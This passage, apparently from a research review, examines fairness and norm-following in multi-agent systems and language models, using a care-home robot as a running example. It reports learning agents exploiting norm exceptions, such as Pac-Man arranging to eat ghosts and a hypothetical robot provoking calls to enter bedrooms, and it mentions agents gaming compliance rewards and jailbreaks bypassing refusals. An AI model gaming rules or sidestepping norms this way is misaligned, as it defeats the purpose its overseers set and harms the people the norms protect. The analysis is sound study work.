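| only Grace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, but nearly all of that loss is to Harold's privacy. Sharing only with Grace has a slightly higher total but a much smaller worst loss, so it ranks first, as it would for any *k* below 0.75. If a designer gave the total more weight than that, the app would share Harold's location with everyone.

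Elessar allows its agents to violate norms. Harold's prohibition affects the decision only through the estimates, so a large enough benefit to Frank could outweigh it.

### The worst loss and the worst-off person

The formula for R finds the largest loss on any single value, although Ajmeri and colleagues describe R as the worst loss to an individual and say that minimising it ensures fairness. Frank loses 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 in total if the app shares only with Grace, while Harold loses 4 if it shares with everyone. If R were the largest total loss to any one person, it would be 4, 4 and 5 for the three options, Q would be 0, 0.50 and 0.67, and the app would share with everyone.

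Comparing how well off people end up, instead of how much they lose, gives a similar answer. By the weighted sum used to measure experience in the simulation, the worst-off person is Harold, at 1.5, if the app shares with everyone or with common friends, and Frank, at 0.5, if it shares only with Grace. So strict maximin would reject sharing only with Grace, which is the option Elessar picks.

Most people would probably still side with Harold, because he would lose something he had expressly told Frank not to give away, and Frank would only miss some fun. But this argument rests on Harold's prohibition and the importance of privacy, and it would hold even if Frank were the worse off of the two.

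The result also depends on which options the designer includes and on people reporting their weights honestly. Without "common friends", which nobody was going to choose, the other two options tie at 0.50. If Frank claimed a weight of 5 for pleasure instead of 2, the app would share with everyone. The researchers acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest that sanctions or something like guilt might help.

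### Fifty-eight students and 580 agents

To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues asked 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men, who they would share their location with in eight situations, including a graduation, a hurricane, a bar they had entered with a fake ID and a drug rehabilitation centre. They then simulated a society of 580 agents, basing the preferences of ten agents on each student's answers. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies: following only the preferences of the agent's own user, picking the most restrictive option and picking the most popular one.

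| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Own user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents over a period. Elessar does best in every column, and it also did best in societies made up mainly of cautious or mainly of careful users. Among users who cared little about privacy, majority voting gave a slightly better average than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383) but a worse minimum.

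The most restrictive strategy did poorly, which matters because a designer might well choose it as the safe default. Sometimes people need others to know where they are. One student, for example, wanted to share their location with everyone when stuck in a hurricane with family.

The simulated agents know their companions' preferences exactly, and the researchers score the agents with the same kind of utilities that the agents use to decide. The simulation therefore shows that Elessar is good at achieving its objective. It does not show whether real companions would feel that the app had treated them fairly, because the companions in the test were simulated.

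### Agreement through argument

Elessar reduces a disagreement to numbers. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, keep the reasons. Their design represents each stakeholder by an "avatar" that supplies norms and claims, and the system builds arguments from them. In their example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room and has to decide whether to do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. It has five arguments to consider:

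- A, from the parents: this is bad behaviour, so the house should tell them and leave the police out of it.
- B, from the law: this is illegal behaviour, so the house should call the police.
- C, from the manufacturer: the house should do good to its customers, which means not reporting them unless the law requires it.
- D, from the child: if the drug is for medical use, smoking it doesn't count as illegal.
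- E, from the house's own observations: the use is recreational.

A and C conflict with B, D undermines B, and E defeats D. The system looks for sets of arguments in which no member attacks another and which can answer every attack from outside. The largest such sets are {B, E}, which supports calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which opposes it.

The system chooses between the two sets of values using a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Under one rule, a set wins if it can match every value in the other set with one that ranks at least as high. The set for calling the police wins under this rule because it includes legality, but the two sets tie under another rule.

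Ajmeri and colleagues object that a decision counts as ethical in this design if everybody agrees on it, even though it may be unfair. In the example, though, the parents haven't agreed to anything. The "agreement" is a consistent set of arguments, selected using the ranking of values. Liao and colleagues say they do not want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image. But if legality ranks first and the system uses the first rule, it will choose a set that rests on legality over any set that does not. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied the ranking.

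The design does handle new facts well. If the drug turned out to be medicine, E would no longer hold, D would defeat B, and the house would not call the police. The parents could follow and check that reasoning. With Elessar, somebody would have to work out how the discovery changed each number.

### Norms that emerge among learners

Elessar's agents receive predefined norms. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) instead let norms emerge among agents that use reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward over time.

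The agents, called RAWL·E, live on a grid where berries grow. Each can move, eat a berry, or throw one to another agent. An agent dies when it runs out of health. In the allotment version, each agent may pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots are richer than others. An agent's well-being is the number of days it could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

An agent compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after each action. It adds 0.4 to its own reward if this minimum has risen and subtracts 0.4 if it has fallen. Woodgate and colleagues call this a self-directed sanction.

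They define the penalty in two ways, however. In the algorithm, an agent loses 0.4 only if the minimum falls. In the description of the experiment, it loses 0.4 whenever it could have raised the minimum and did something else, which is morally far more demanding. If an agent eats its last berry while a neighbour is starving, and the neighbour's well-being does not change, only the second version penalises the agent for not throwing the berry.

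The agents also keep a list of behaviours in the form "if this, then that". A behaviour becomes a norm once 90 per cent of the agents adopt it, which is the usual threshold. As there are only four agents, all of them must adopt it. Under one norm that emerged, an agent throws a berry if its own health is high, it has a medium supply of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low.

These norms have no "must" and no "or else", so in Crawford and Ostrom's terms they are strategies. In the published algorithms, an agent chooses its action from what it has learned about rewards and only then updates the list of norms, so the list records what the agents do but doesn't guide it.

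Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E with ordinary learning agents in 2,000 runs. The ordinary agents also received a reward for throwing berries, but had no sanction tied to the worst-off. These are the average results for the allotments:

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
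| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of run, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

(The paper's running text gives the ordinary agents' total well-being as 20.60, which is really the number of berries that the RAWL·E agents ate.)

Inequality halved, the worst-off agent's well-being rose by about half, and the group was no worse off overall. But the sanction rewards agents for raising the lowest well-being, so that rise is close to what the researchers trained them to produce. The number of berries the worst-fed agent ate is a more independent test, and its improvement was not statistically significant. Inequality in berries eaten did fall significantly, from 0.14 to 0.06, so the benefit extended beyond the measure used in the reward.

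A world with four agents and some berries leaves out most of what makes fairness hard. For example, every agent can see how the others are doing, and they all need the same thing. Woodgate and colleagues accept that their simple scenarios limit how far the results apply to the real world. In the care home, the robot would first have to find out who was worst off, and Ruth might disagree with its conclusion.

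An earlier design gives agents something closer to guilt. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, simulate vehicles at a junction, where a norm may emerge that gives one road the right of way. If that road is busy, a driver on the other one could wait indefinitely. Each agent *i* therefore compares its own accumulated cost with that of the agent *j* it is holding up:

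guilt = −β × max(cost of *j* − cost of *i* − *c*, 0)

Here β is the agent's propensity to feel guilt, and *c* is how much inequality it tolerates before feeling any. If *j* has waited 20 seconds and *i* has waited 3, then with *c* = 5 and β = 0.5, *i*'s guilt is −6. The guilt accumulates until *i* gives way. The researchers use maximin only to measure how fair the results are. The agents respond to the gap between two drivers' waiting times, so they do not need to know who is worst off in the system.

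### Averaging the principles

If every principle gives bad guidance in some cases, an agent might do better by combining several. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) tests this with an agent design called PriENE. After each action, a PriENE agent checks whether total well-being has risen (utilitarianism), whether the lowest individual level has risen (maximin), and whether people's distance from the average has shrunk (egalitarianism). Each check produces a sanction, which can be positive or negative, and the agent adds the average of the three to its ordinary reward, which represents egoism. If an action raises the total but lowers the minimum and increases inequality, the agent receives a third of the full penalty.

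The researchers used a similar berry world, in which each agent could collect berries of only one colour and some colours were more plentiful than others. They compared PriENE agents with agents that followed a single principle.

| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Fewest berries | Total berries | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
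| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE comes first or second on all four measures, which supports combining principles. These are preliminary results from a short abstract that reports no significance tests, so the difference between 0.37 and 0.38 may be due to chance.

The maximin row is more surprising. Agents trained to help the worst-off barely raised the minimum, to 2.09 compared with 2.06 for egoists. Yet they produced the highest total, ahead of the utilitarian agents that were trying to maximise it. The egalitarian agents did most for the worst-off. Training an agent with sanctions based on a principle evidently doesn't guarantee the outcome the principle calls for.

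One likely reason is that the sanction responds to single steps, and walking towards a distant berry to feed a starving neighbour does not raise the minimum until the berry arrives. The maximin signal also concerns one agent at a time, whereas the egalitarian signal responds to changes in every agent's position.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) applies maximin to each agent's total return over a whole run. Its agents must share a burdensome cleaning job. If eight of them earn 200 each and two permanent cleaners lose 100 each, the average is 140, but the maximin score is −100. A language model searching for policies with a high maximin score produced one that rotates the job. Checking after each step whether the minimum had risen would not reveal the benefit of taking turns.

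Strengthening an incentive can also have unexpected effects. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives learners in this game fairness as a second objective alongside personal gain. As the pressure to be fair increases, the responders' strategy does not shift steadily in one direction. A designer who finds an agent too selfish therefore can't assume that strengthening the same sanction will fix it.

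### Rules that a reward cannot outweigh

A RAWL·E agent will still take an action that brings a sanction of 0.4 if the reward is large enough. Woodgate and colleagues themselves suggest combining such incentives with the explicit prevention of unethical outcomes. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) provides one way to prevent them. It leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a "normative supervisor", which checks every available action against a written set of norms and removes those that would violate a norm. The agent then chooses the one it ranks highest from the remaining actions.

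The researchers tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of pellets while avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for extra points. The researchers imposed a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts. The supervisor also needed constitutive norms to connect the ban to moves in the maze. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could enter the same square.

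| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue, orange) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Also keep off power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0, 0 |
| Also keep out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0, 0 |

Under the vegan norm, Pac-Man scored fewer points but won almost as many games. Nearly all the remaining violations occurred when scared ghosts approached from both sides and every move risked eating one. The supervisor then picks the "lesser evil", the move that would break the fewest norms. This is a crude test because two trivial violations count as worse than one grave one.

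The last two rows show the weakness of adding norms after training. In the last row, Pac-Man cannot win because the forbidden areas contain food it needs. In the row above, it could have won without eating power pellets, but it lost six games in seven. The trained agent has no information about the ban, so it keeps trying to cross a forbidden square. When the supervisor blocks that move, the agent's next-best move may be to stand still, and Pac-Man can wait there until a ghost arrives.

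An agent that learned under the norms could plan a way round. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore uses the same supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent, and found that this works whatever the size of the punishment. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a later method in which designers had to tune the punishments by trial and error, which was awkward when norms conflicted. To avoid this, Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective and rank the norms by priority. An algorithm then calculates punishments large enough that an agent which learns optimal behaviour violates the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the most important. In one test, the agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market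 by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. The agent crossed a dangerous area once because it had no other way to reach the market, but later declined a second crossing that would have brought in more resources.

The same researchers punish violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent can comply with some rules trivially. A car that earns a reward whenever it satisfies "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" also earns it when there are no pedestrians. The car may therefore learn to linger on empty roads to collect more rewards.

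Learning agents can also exploit exceptions to norms. Neufeld and colleagues tested a norm that allowed Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it had eaten one. In 1,000 games, the agent broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. According to them, the extra points taught the agent to get into positions where it could not avoid eating the first ghost. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of conduct "norm avoidance" and proposes ways to reduce it. Similarly, a care robot that may enter bedrooms only when a resident calls out could learn to make noise in the corridor until someone does, and every entry would still comply with the norm.

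Alcaraz's own design combines the supervisor with the Jiminy approach. Advisers representing different stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the circumstances, and the learning agent receives the verdict. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data, so that nobody has to write them all by hand. This brings back some of the risk of learning from existing practice, since the data may come from unfair decisions.

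### From "is" to "ought"

That risk is the main reason Woodgate and colleagues give for starting from philosophy. Many other designs learn norms from what people do or prefer. But the fact that people do something doesn't show that they ought to, a point philosophers trace to David Hume. If the night staff always enter Ruth's room without knocking, a robot that learns from them will do the same. Woodgate and colleagues argue that maximin helps avoid this mistake because its justification comes from philosophical reasoning rather than current behaviour.

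An agent needs some standard other than common practice if it is to improve on common practice. A robot that gave priority to the worst-off resident might start knocking even if no nurse did. It is less clear that the is-ought gap separates the two kinds of design. A maximin agent in effect reasons that it ought to raise the minimum, that throwing a berry would do so, and that it therefore ought to throw the berry. The first premise is already an "ought", supplied by a programmer. An agent that follows the majority can reason in the same way from the premise that it ought to do what most people prefer. Neither agent derives an "ought" from an "is". They start from different moral premises, so the case for maximin has to be that its premise is better.

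Rawls argued for maximin, and other philosophers have argued against it. The papers on agents mostly do not address this debate. Woodgate and colleagues introduce maximin as a "widely respected" principle, and Ajmeri and colleagues call Rawls's theory arguably the leading one. These are facts about what philosophers think, and using them as reasons to adopt the principle would be the move from "is" to "ought" that Woodgate and colleagues warn against.

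RAWL·E also identifies norms by what agents do. A behaviour becomes a norm when 90 per cent of agents have adopted it, and nothing checks whether maximin would approve of it. The sanction makes kind habits more likely, but a selfish habit that all four agents shared would also count as a norm. PriENE's maximin society, with its minimum of 2.09, is a reason not to judge whether a norm is ethical by the principle used in training.

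Designers also need to consider people's preferences. To help the worst-off resident, a robot needs to know what is good for her, and her own view is the best evidence. A robot that measured Ruth's well-being only by her physical safety could follow maximin perfectly and send a nurse every time she slipped, even if she didn't want one. Woodgate raises a version of this problem, warning that AI built on a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers and machine ethicists have the right to choose an agent's ethics. The supervisor in their system leaves that choice open, since anyone with access to the written norms can replace them without retraining the agent. In RAWL·E, changing the principle requires retraining the agents, so residents who objected to it would have to persuade the developers.

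## Language models as norm-aware agents

The agents in the last two sections follow norms that a programmer built into their plans, rewards or supervisors. A language-model agent instead uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, to make its decisions. If the care home built its robot this way, the manager could instruct it in ordinary English to call the duty nurse when a resident has fallen, unless the resident is awake and says no. The model would have to recognise when this norm applies, detect violations, work out what follows from the norm, and act on it.

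### Norms in plain English

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, point out that older methods require people to encode every norm in logic by hand, which has limited those methods to simplified environments. A language model can read the norm as the manager wrote it, so she can change the norm by editing a sentence. With the BDI design of Winikoff and colleagues, a programmer would have to write a new tree and find every plan that the norm affects.

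The drawback is that nobody can guarantee what the model will do. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that books flights to a conference. One time it chooses a flight home after the last session, and the next time it chooses one that morning because the ticket is on sale. The user could have ruled out the morning flight in the instructions, but only if they had anticipated it.

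The SLEEC tools could still find the clash between a fall and a fire, since that check concerns only the rules. But to verify that the robot obeys the rules, engineers need a description of how it decides, and a language model's billions of numerical weights don't provide one they can check in the same way. The model can output reasons for an answer, but these may not be what produced it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites research in which models gave valid-looking reasoning for conclusions that came from how the question was framed.

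### Recognising a norm

Someone in a shared kitchen asks a robot for a mug. Of the three within reach, one is clean and two have old coffee in them. Most people would expect the clean one because of an unstated norm. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 9,000 written scenes of this kind. The scenes covered seven norms about cleaning, cooking and serving, and two conflicts in which one task takes priority over another.

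Given only a description of the scene, the models picked the expected object 28 to 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did best. Adding a description of the scene in formal logic barely changed the average. Also listing the norms raised the average from about 44 to 71 per cent, and GPT-4.1's score from 59.6 to 99.6 per cent.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models know little about unstated social norms but can follow norms once they have them. The first conclusion is doubtful, because people did not agree on the answers either. The researchers had shown 120 scenes to 210 people and built the test from the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those 51, weighting the published figures by the number of answers, people chose only the expected object in about half of their answers, chose it along with others in about a third, and left it out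 in the rest. The comparison is rough, since people could tick several objects, but it does not suggest that a score of 57 per cent reflects ignorance of the norms. A person who was unsure which mug to pass would also ask, and the test did not allow that.

The second half is better supported and more useful. If the home wants its robot to knock, it should write that down, even though no human nurse would need to be told. The list in the experiment had only nine entries, so it is unclear how well this works with a long rulebook.

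A model can also make the opposite mistake and see an obligation where there is none. "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is advice, not an obligation. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether everyday sentences were deontic, meaning that they expressed an obligation, with and without an added "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". GPT-4o classified 2 per cent of the sentences as deontic without such a word and 98 per cent with one. The researchers also had people and GPT-4o rate the strength of the obligation from 0 to 5.

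| Sentences | People, no keyword | People, keyword | GPT-4o, no keyword | GPT-4o, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| About duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

The keyword affects people too, but it moves GPT-4o almost from one end of the scale to the other.

This is partly due to how the question was worded. Grammatically, a sentence containing "should" is often deontic, whether or not anyone has a real duty. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the keyword. Other models still answered yes more often when the keyword was present.

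The bottom row of the table is more worrying for a care home. Without a keyword, GPT-4o barely recognized the duties, while people rated them above 3 out of 5. A typical case is a father who updates his children's emergency contact details at school. Much of what a home expects of its staff is also stated without a keyword. "We wait for an answer before going in" contains no "must", so a robot could mistake it for a description of what people do.

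Park and colleagues reduced these errors by showing the models four labelled examples and telling them to reason about the meaning before answering. When a keyword was present, the models had called an average of 88 per cent of everyday sentences obligations. This fell to 28 per cent, while the share for real duties stayed at 95 per cent. They also wrote 110 scenarios in which somebody cannot fulfil an obligation and asked the models whether that person must still comply. The keywords made no consistent difference to the answers, so a model that mislabels a sentence will not necessarily act on the mistake.

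### Detecting a violation

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote thirty very short stories, with six versions for each of five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not jumping a queue. In some versions, a character follows the norm and either is praised or isn't. In others, a character breaks the norm and gets away with it, receives gentle advice, or is scolded. In the last version, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who stood by and said nothing. The researchers also turned the stories into four-panel comic strips, and asked five models eight questions about each story in each form.

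On average, the models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly for the text and 84 per cent for the comics. GPT-4o was best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick was worst, with 92 and 77.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Six of the eight questions ask for a yes or a no, and the answer is usually no. For example, only one version in six includes praise. Given how the stories are designed, a program that always answered "no" to these six questions would get 69 per cent of them right without reading the stories. The researchers also generated the stories to present each norm clearly, whereas a robot in a corridor has to pick the violation out of everything else going on.

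The models scored lowest on the last version, where the norm is about punishing people who fail to punish. Their median score was 75 per cent, compared with about 96 for simple violations. Institutions depend on norms of this kind, such as the inspectorate's duty to fine the home if the manager fails to withdraw a faulty robot. A model that cannot follow the norms once the manager fails to act could not monitor the manager.

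### Reasoning from a norm

An agent needs to be able to infer that an obligatory action is also permitted. For example, a robot may be required to call the nurse but forbidden to pass on what it sees in a bedroom without permission. It then has to work out that the duty to call includes permission to call.

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the inference from "must" to "may" and on ten others like it. Without worked examples, the models accepted this inference between 38 and 82 per cent of the time. They did much better on the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". GPT-4o scored 57 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second.

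Some of these failures come from a flaw in the test. The researchers expressed permission in five ways, including "you can choose to". GPT-4o did not accept that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", because a choice suggests that you may also decline. In ordinary English, GPT-4o is right. If the five wordings were equally common, a model that always rejected this one and accepted the others would score 80 per cent. GPT-4o scored 82 per cent with worked examples and 78 per cent when it reasoned step by step. This wording may therefore account for nearly all of its errors in those two settings, but it cannot account for the score of 57 per cent.

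A puzzle that the legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941 raises a similar doubt about the answer key. In standard deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it". Hardly anyone accepts this inference, because it suggests that burning the letter would fulfil the obligation. Ozeki and colleagues follow ordinary judgement and count it as an error. That seems right for an agent that has to act, but a model that correctly applied standard deontic logic would be marked wrong. GPT-4o gave the expected answer 40 per cent of the time without examples and every time with them.

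The effect of content is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o scored 94 per cent when the norms agreed with common sense and 72 per cent when they contradicted it. On inferring "must not" from "not permitted", its score fell from 100 per cent to 45 per cent. Many of the norms that contradicted common sense were very strange (one said that parents need not care for their children), but institutions do have rules that surprise outsiders. A care home, for example, may forbid staff to lift a fallen resident before a nurse has examined her, because lifting her could make an injury worse. Written norms are most needed in cases like this, and a robot that reasons well only about norms it would have guessed is least reliable in them.

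The models also did poorly on arguments that contain a "not". For example, "first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" do not imply that Mia need not submit any, because another rule may require her to. Giving GPT-4o one worked example of each pattern raised its overall score on the eleven single-step inferences from 84 to 97 per cent. Ozeki and colleagues warn that the model may only have matched the form of the sentences.

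### Which models, and what they had to do

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models, Gemma 2, Qwen2, Exaone |
| Ozeki and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 |
| Abrams and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, and ten small models from the Granite, Phi, Llama and Qwen families |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Llama 4 Maverick |

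The newest models in the four studies, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, date from April 2025, and none of the studies includes a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Current models are much better at logic, so the scores probably understate what they can do. The results are more useful as a list of mistakes to look for: missing an unwritten duty, losing track of who should punish whom, and reinterpreting an unfamiliar rule to fit common sense.

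The other limitation is that all four studies only ask models questions, and using a newer model would not change that. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, warn that talking about a norm is not the same as complying with it. For example, a model could correctly answer every question about knocking and still open a door without knocking.

### Do trained norms carry over?

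A language model gets some of its norms from written instructions and others from training. Its developer hopes that the trained behavior will carry over to situations the training did not include. Sarma expects that it will not, because developers can train a model only against violations they have already noticed. In Sarma's view, a model that has learned not to invent legal citations will still invent medical records or financial data when people use it to work with those. Sarma also cites jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a model's training, as a sign that trained refusals can fail.

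Some human habits do carry over to language models, including unwanted ones. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which models answered factual questions correctly when asked alone, but in many cases switched to a wrong answer after reading that several simulated participants had given it. These participants existed only as text and could not reward or punish the models. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models had learned to conform from text written by people, who risk something when they disagree with a group. Further training to follow instructions reduced the habit sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with.

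A developer needs a norm taught in one setting to hold in another, which the experiment did not test. A care home that trained its robot on a thousand bedroom falls would still have to find out how the robot responds when a resident has locked herself in a bathroom.

### Can enough reward buy any norm?

Sarma's doubts about training rest on a more general argument that an agent must meet two conditions to respond to norms. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would score higher. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. This method combines accuracy, politeness, safety and all other qualities into one number. According to Sarma, a system that maximises such a number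 cannot meet either condition. For example, if accuracy were worth 100 points and pleasing the user 101, the system would give up accuracy to please the user.

The example works only if pleasing the user can add 101 to the system's score. If it can add at most 10, the system would never give up accuracy to please the user. More generally, an agent that maximises its score will never knowingly choose a violation over a compliant alternative if the penalty, *P*, is greater than the most it can gain from the violation, *G*. Neufeld and her colleagues use much the same principle to calculate punishments for their learning agents.

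Sarma replies that even a strict ranking of values has a threshold, at which the agent stops improving the first value and turns to the second. That may be true of a value such as safety, which an agent can always promote further, but an agent either complies with a norm or violates it. Once the robot has complied, it cannot comply any further, and its other aims can only help it choose among the compliant options. Sileno and Zurek's formula combines norms and values in this way, and it is itself a maximisation.

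Sarma has a better argument when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the robot loses 100 points if it films a resident undressing and gains 10 by keeping its camera on as it enters a room. It will keep the camera on whenever it puts the chance of filming someone undressing below 10 per cent. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers this threshold to 0.1 per cent, but never to zero, so the robot will still accept a small risk of crossing the boundary if the benefit is large enough. An agent with absolute boundaries has a similar problem, though. It can never be quite certain that nobody is undressing, so unless it stays out of every bedroom, it must also decide how much risk to accept.

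The argument also assumes that maximising an objective "exhaustively" determines everything a language model does. Training adjusts a model's weights to raise a score, but the finished model normally doesn't use that score when it writes an answer. It calculates which words are likely to come next and picks among them. Sarma accepts this kind of distinction for people. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but it left us with mechanisms that work by their own logic, including some that let us stop and think. If optimisation can produce a creature that is not itself an optimiser, we need a reason why training could not do the same. Sarma's reason is that everything in the model ends up as a score for the next word. This doesn't show that the model has no principles, since a person can have principles even though everything in their brain ends up as a movement or the lack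 of one.

It is unclear what evidence could settle whether language models respond to norms. Sarma holds that outside observation can prove the absence of norm-responsiveness but never its presence, and treats flattery, invented facts and rationalisation as signs of absence, though people do all three. Sarma does make one testable prediction, that training can fix violations only one kind at a time. It would be wrong if training a model not to invent legal citations also stopped it from inventing medical records. Like Sarma, Dignum and Dignum are unwilling to infer much from good behaviour. So is Sifakis (2026), who says in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that trustworthy agency also requires the ability to understand and take account of norms. But Sifakis proposes combining learned components with symbolic reasoning, and examining how an agent uses its knowledge as well as what it does.

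Sarma does not claim that such systems are ungovernable. A filter can block forbidden outputs, as the normative supervisor did in Pac-Man, but Sarma calls this managing an instrument from outside. It may make no difference to Ruth whether the robot respects her privacy or a filter stops it from filming her, until a situation arises that the filter's designers did not anticipate.

### Norms that are meant to bend

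A deeper difficulty with asking for absolute boundaries is that most norms don't have them. Dignum and Dignum write that a norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to violate it. When a woman is about to give birth, everyone accepts that her partner will speed on the way to the hospital. An employee follows a manager's orders at work, but a secretary who brings coffee to a meeting need not deliver it to the manager's house. These exceptions show what each norm is for. An agent with unbreakable constraints would act the same way in ordinary situations, but in cases like these it would follow the norm even when doing so didn't serve its purpose.

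By Sarma's standard, the partner who speeds has only a strong preference about speeding, not a boundary. Sarma could accept this, since the argument requires only that *some* boundaries be absolute. But a driver who speeds because a baby is coming still takes the speed limit seriously, while one who speeds because a passenger has offered fifty euros does not, even though both have let something outweigh it. So it seems more useful to ask which considerations can outweigh a norm than whether any can.

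Experimenters could test a language model on that question. Suppose the home tells its robot to keep Ruth's medical record confidential. A paramedic asks about her allergies while she lies unconscious, and on another day a nephew asks for the same information and promises the robot an excellent rating. If the robot refuses both, it is applying the rule without regard to its purpose, and if it tells both, it has no norm. If it tells the paramedic and refuses the nephew, even as the nephew's offers improve, it responds to the norm in the sense that matters to the home, regardless of how it works internally.

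Dignum and Dignum doubt that language models can learn to reason about norms from text. People violate norms rarely and for many different reasons, so even a huge collection of text contains few examples of each kind of violation, and most of the text comes from Western societies. They report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about fat people, giving a standard explanation, but readily told one about tall people. They take this as a sign that somebody added the norm by hand for one case. Their evidence is a single anecdote about a product that changes often, and one could defend treating the two jokes differently.

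### A hand-built agent around the model

Their own proposal is to start with a traditional agent, such as a BDI agent, and use the language model for parts of the job. The agent would belong to an institution with written roles and norms. The model would work out the practical details of a complex action, and the agent would check that the action had the expected result. In the flight example, the hand-built part would hold the commitment to attend the whole conference, so it would reject the cheap morning flight no matter how the model had found it.

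Another advantage of the design is that the agent can give up. A traditional agent that has run out of plans stops and asks. Dignum and Dignum describe an assistant that cannot get an appointment with the right person and instead makes one with somebody else who is free. They think a bad result is often worse than none, especially when other agents act on it and people have to undo many steps later.

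They offer this as a position and report no experiment. The results of Abrams and colleagues give it some indirect support, since listing the norms helped nearly every model but describing the scene in logic did not. This suggests that a model benefits more from being given the norms, in whatever language, than from formal notation itself.

The proposal's weak point is the check on the language model. A program can easily compare the date of a flight with the dates of a conference, but it can't so easily determine whether the robot spoke to Ruth respectfully, or whether her "I'm fine" was a refusal of help or an attempt to be polite. The home would want a language model for these judgements, and using a second one to check the first would bring back the problem the hand-built agent was meant to solve. The proposal therefore suits norms with a clear test of compliance. For other norms, the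 hand-built part can at least limit the damage by restricting which actions the model may take without asking anyone.

### What is at stake for a language model?

In Winikoff and colleagues' example, a fine deters the commuter because a programmer told it to prefer cheaper plans. It isn't obvious how a fine would influence a language model's choices. Anagnou and Salge argue that most experiments on norms among language-model agents avoid this question by giving the answer in the prompt.

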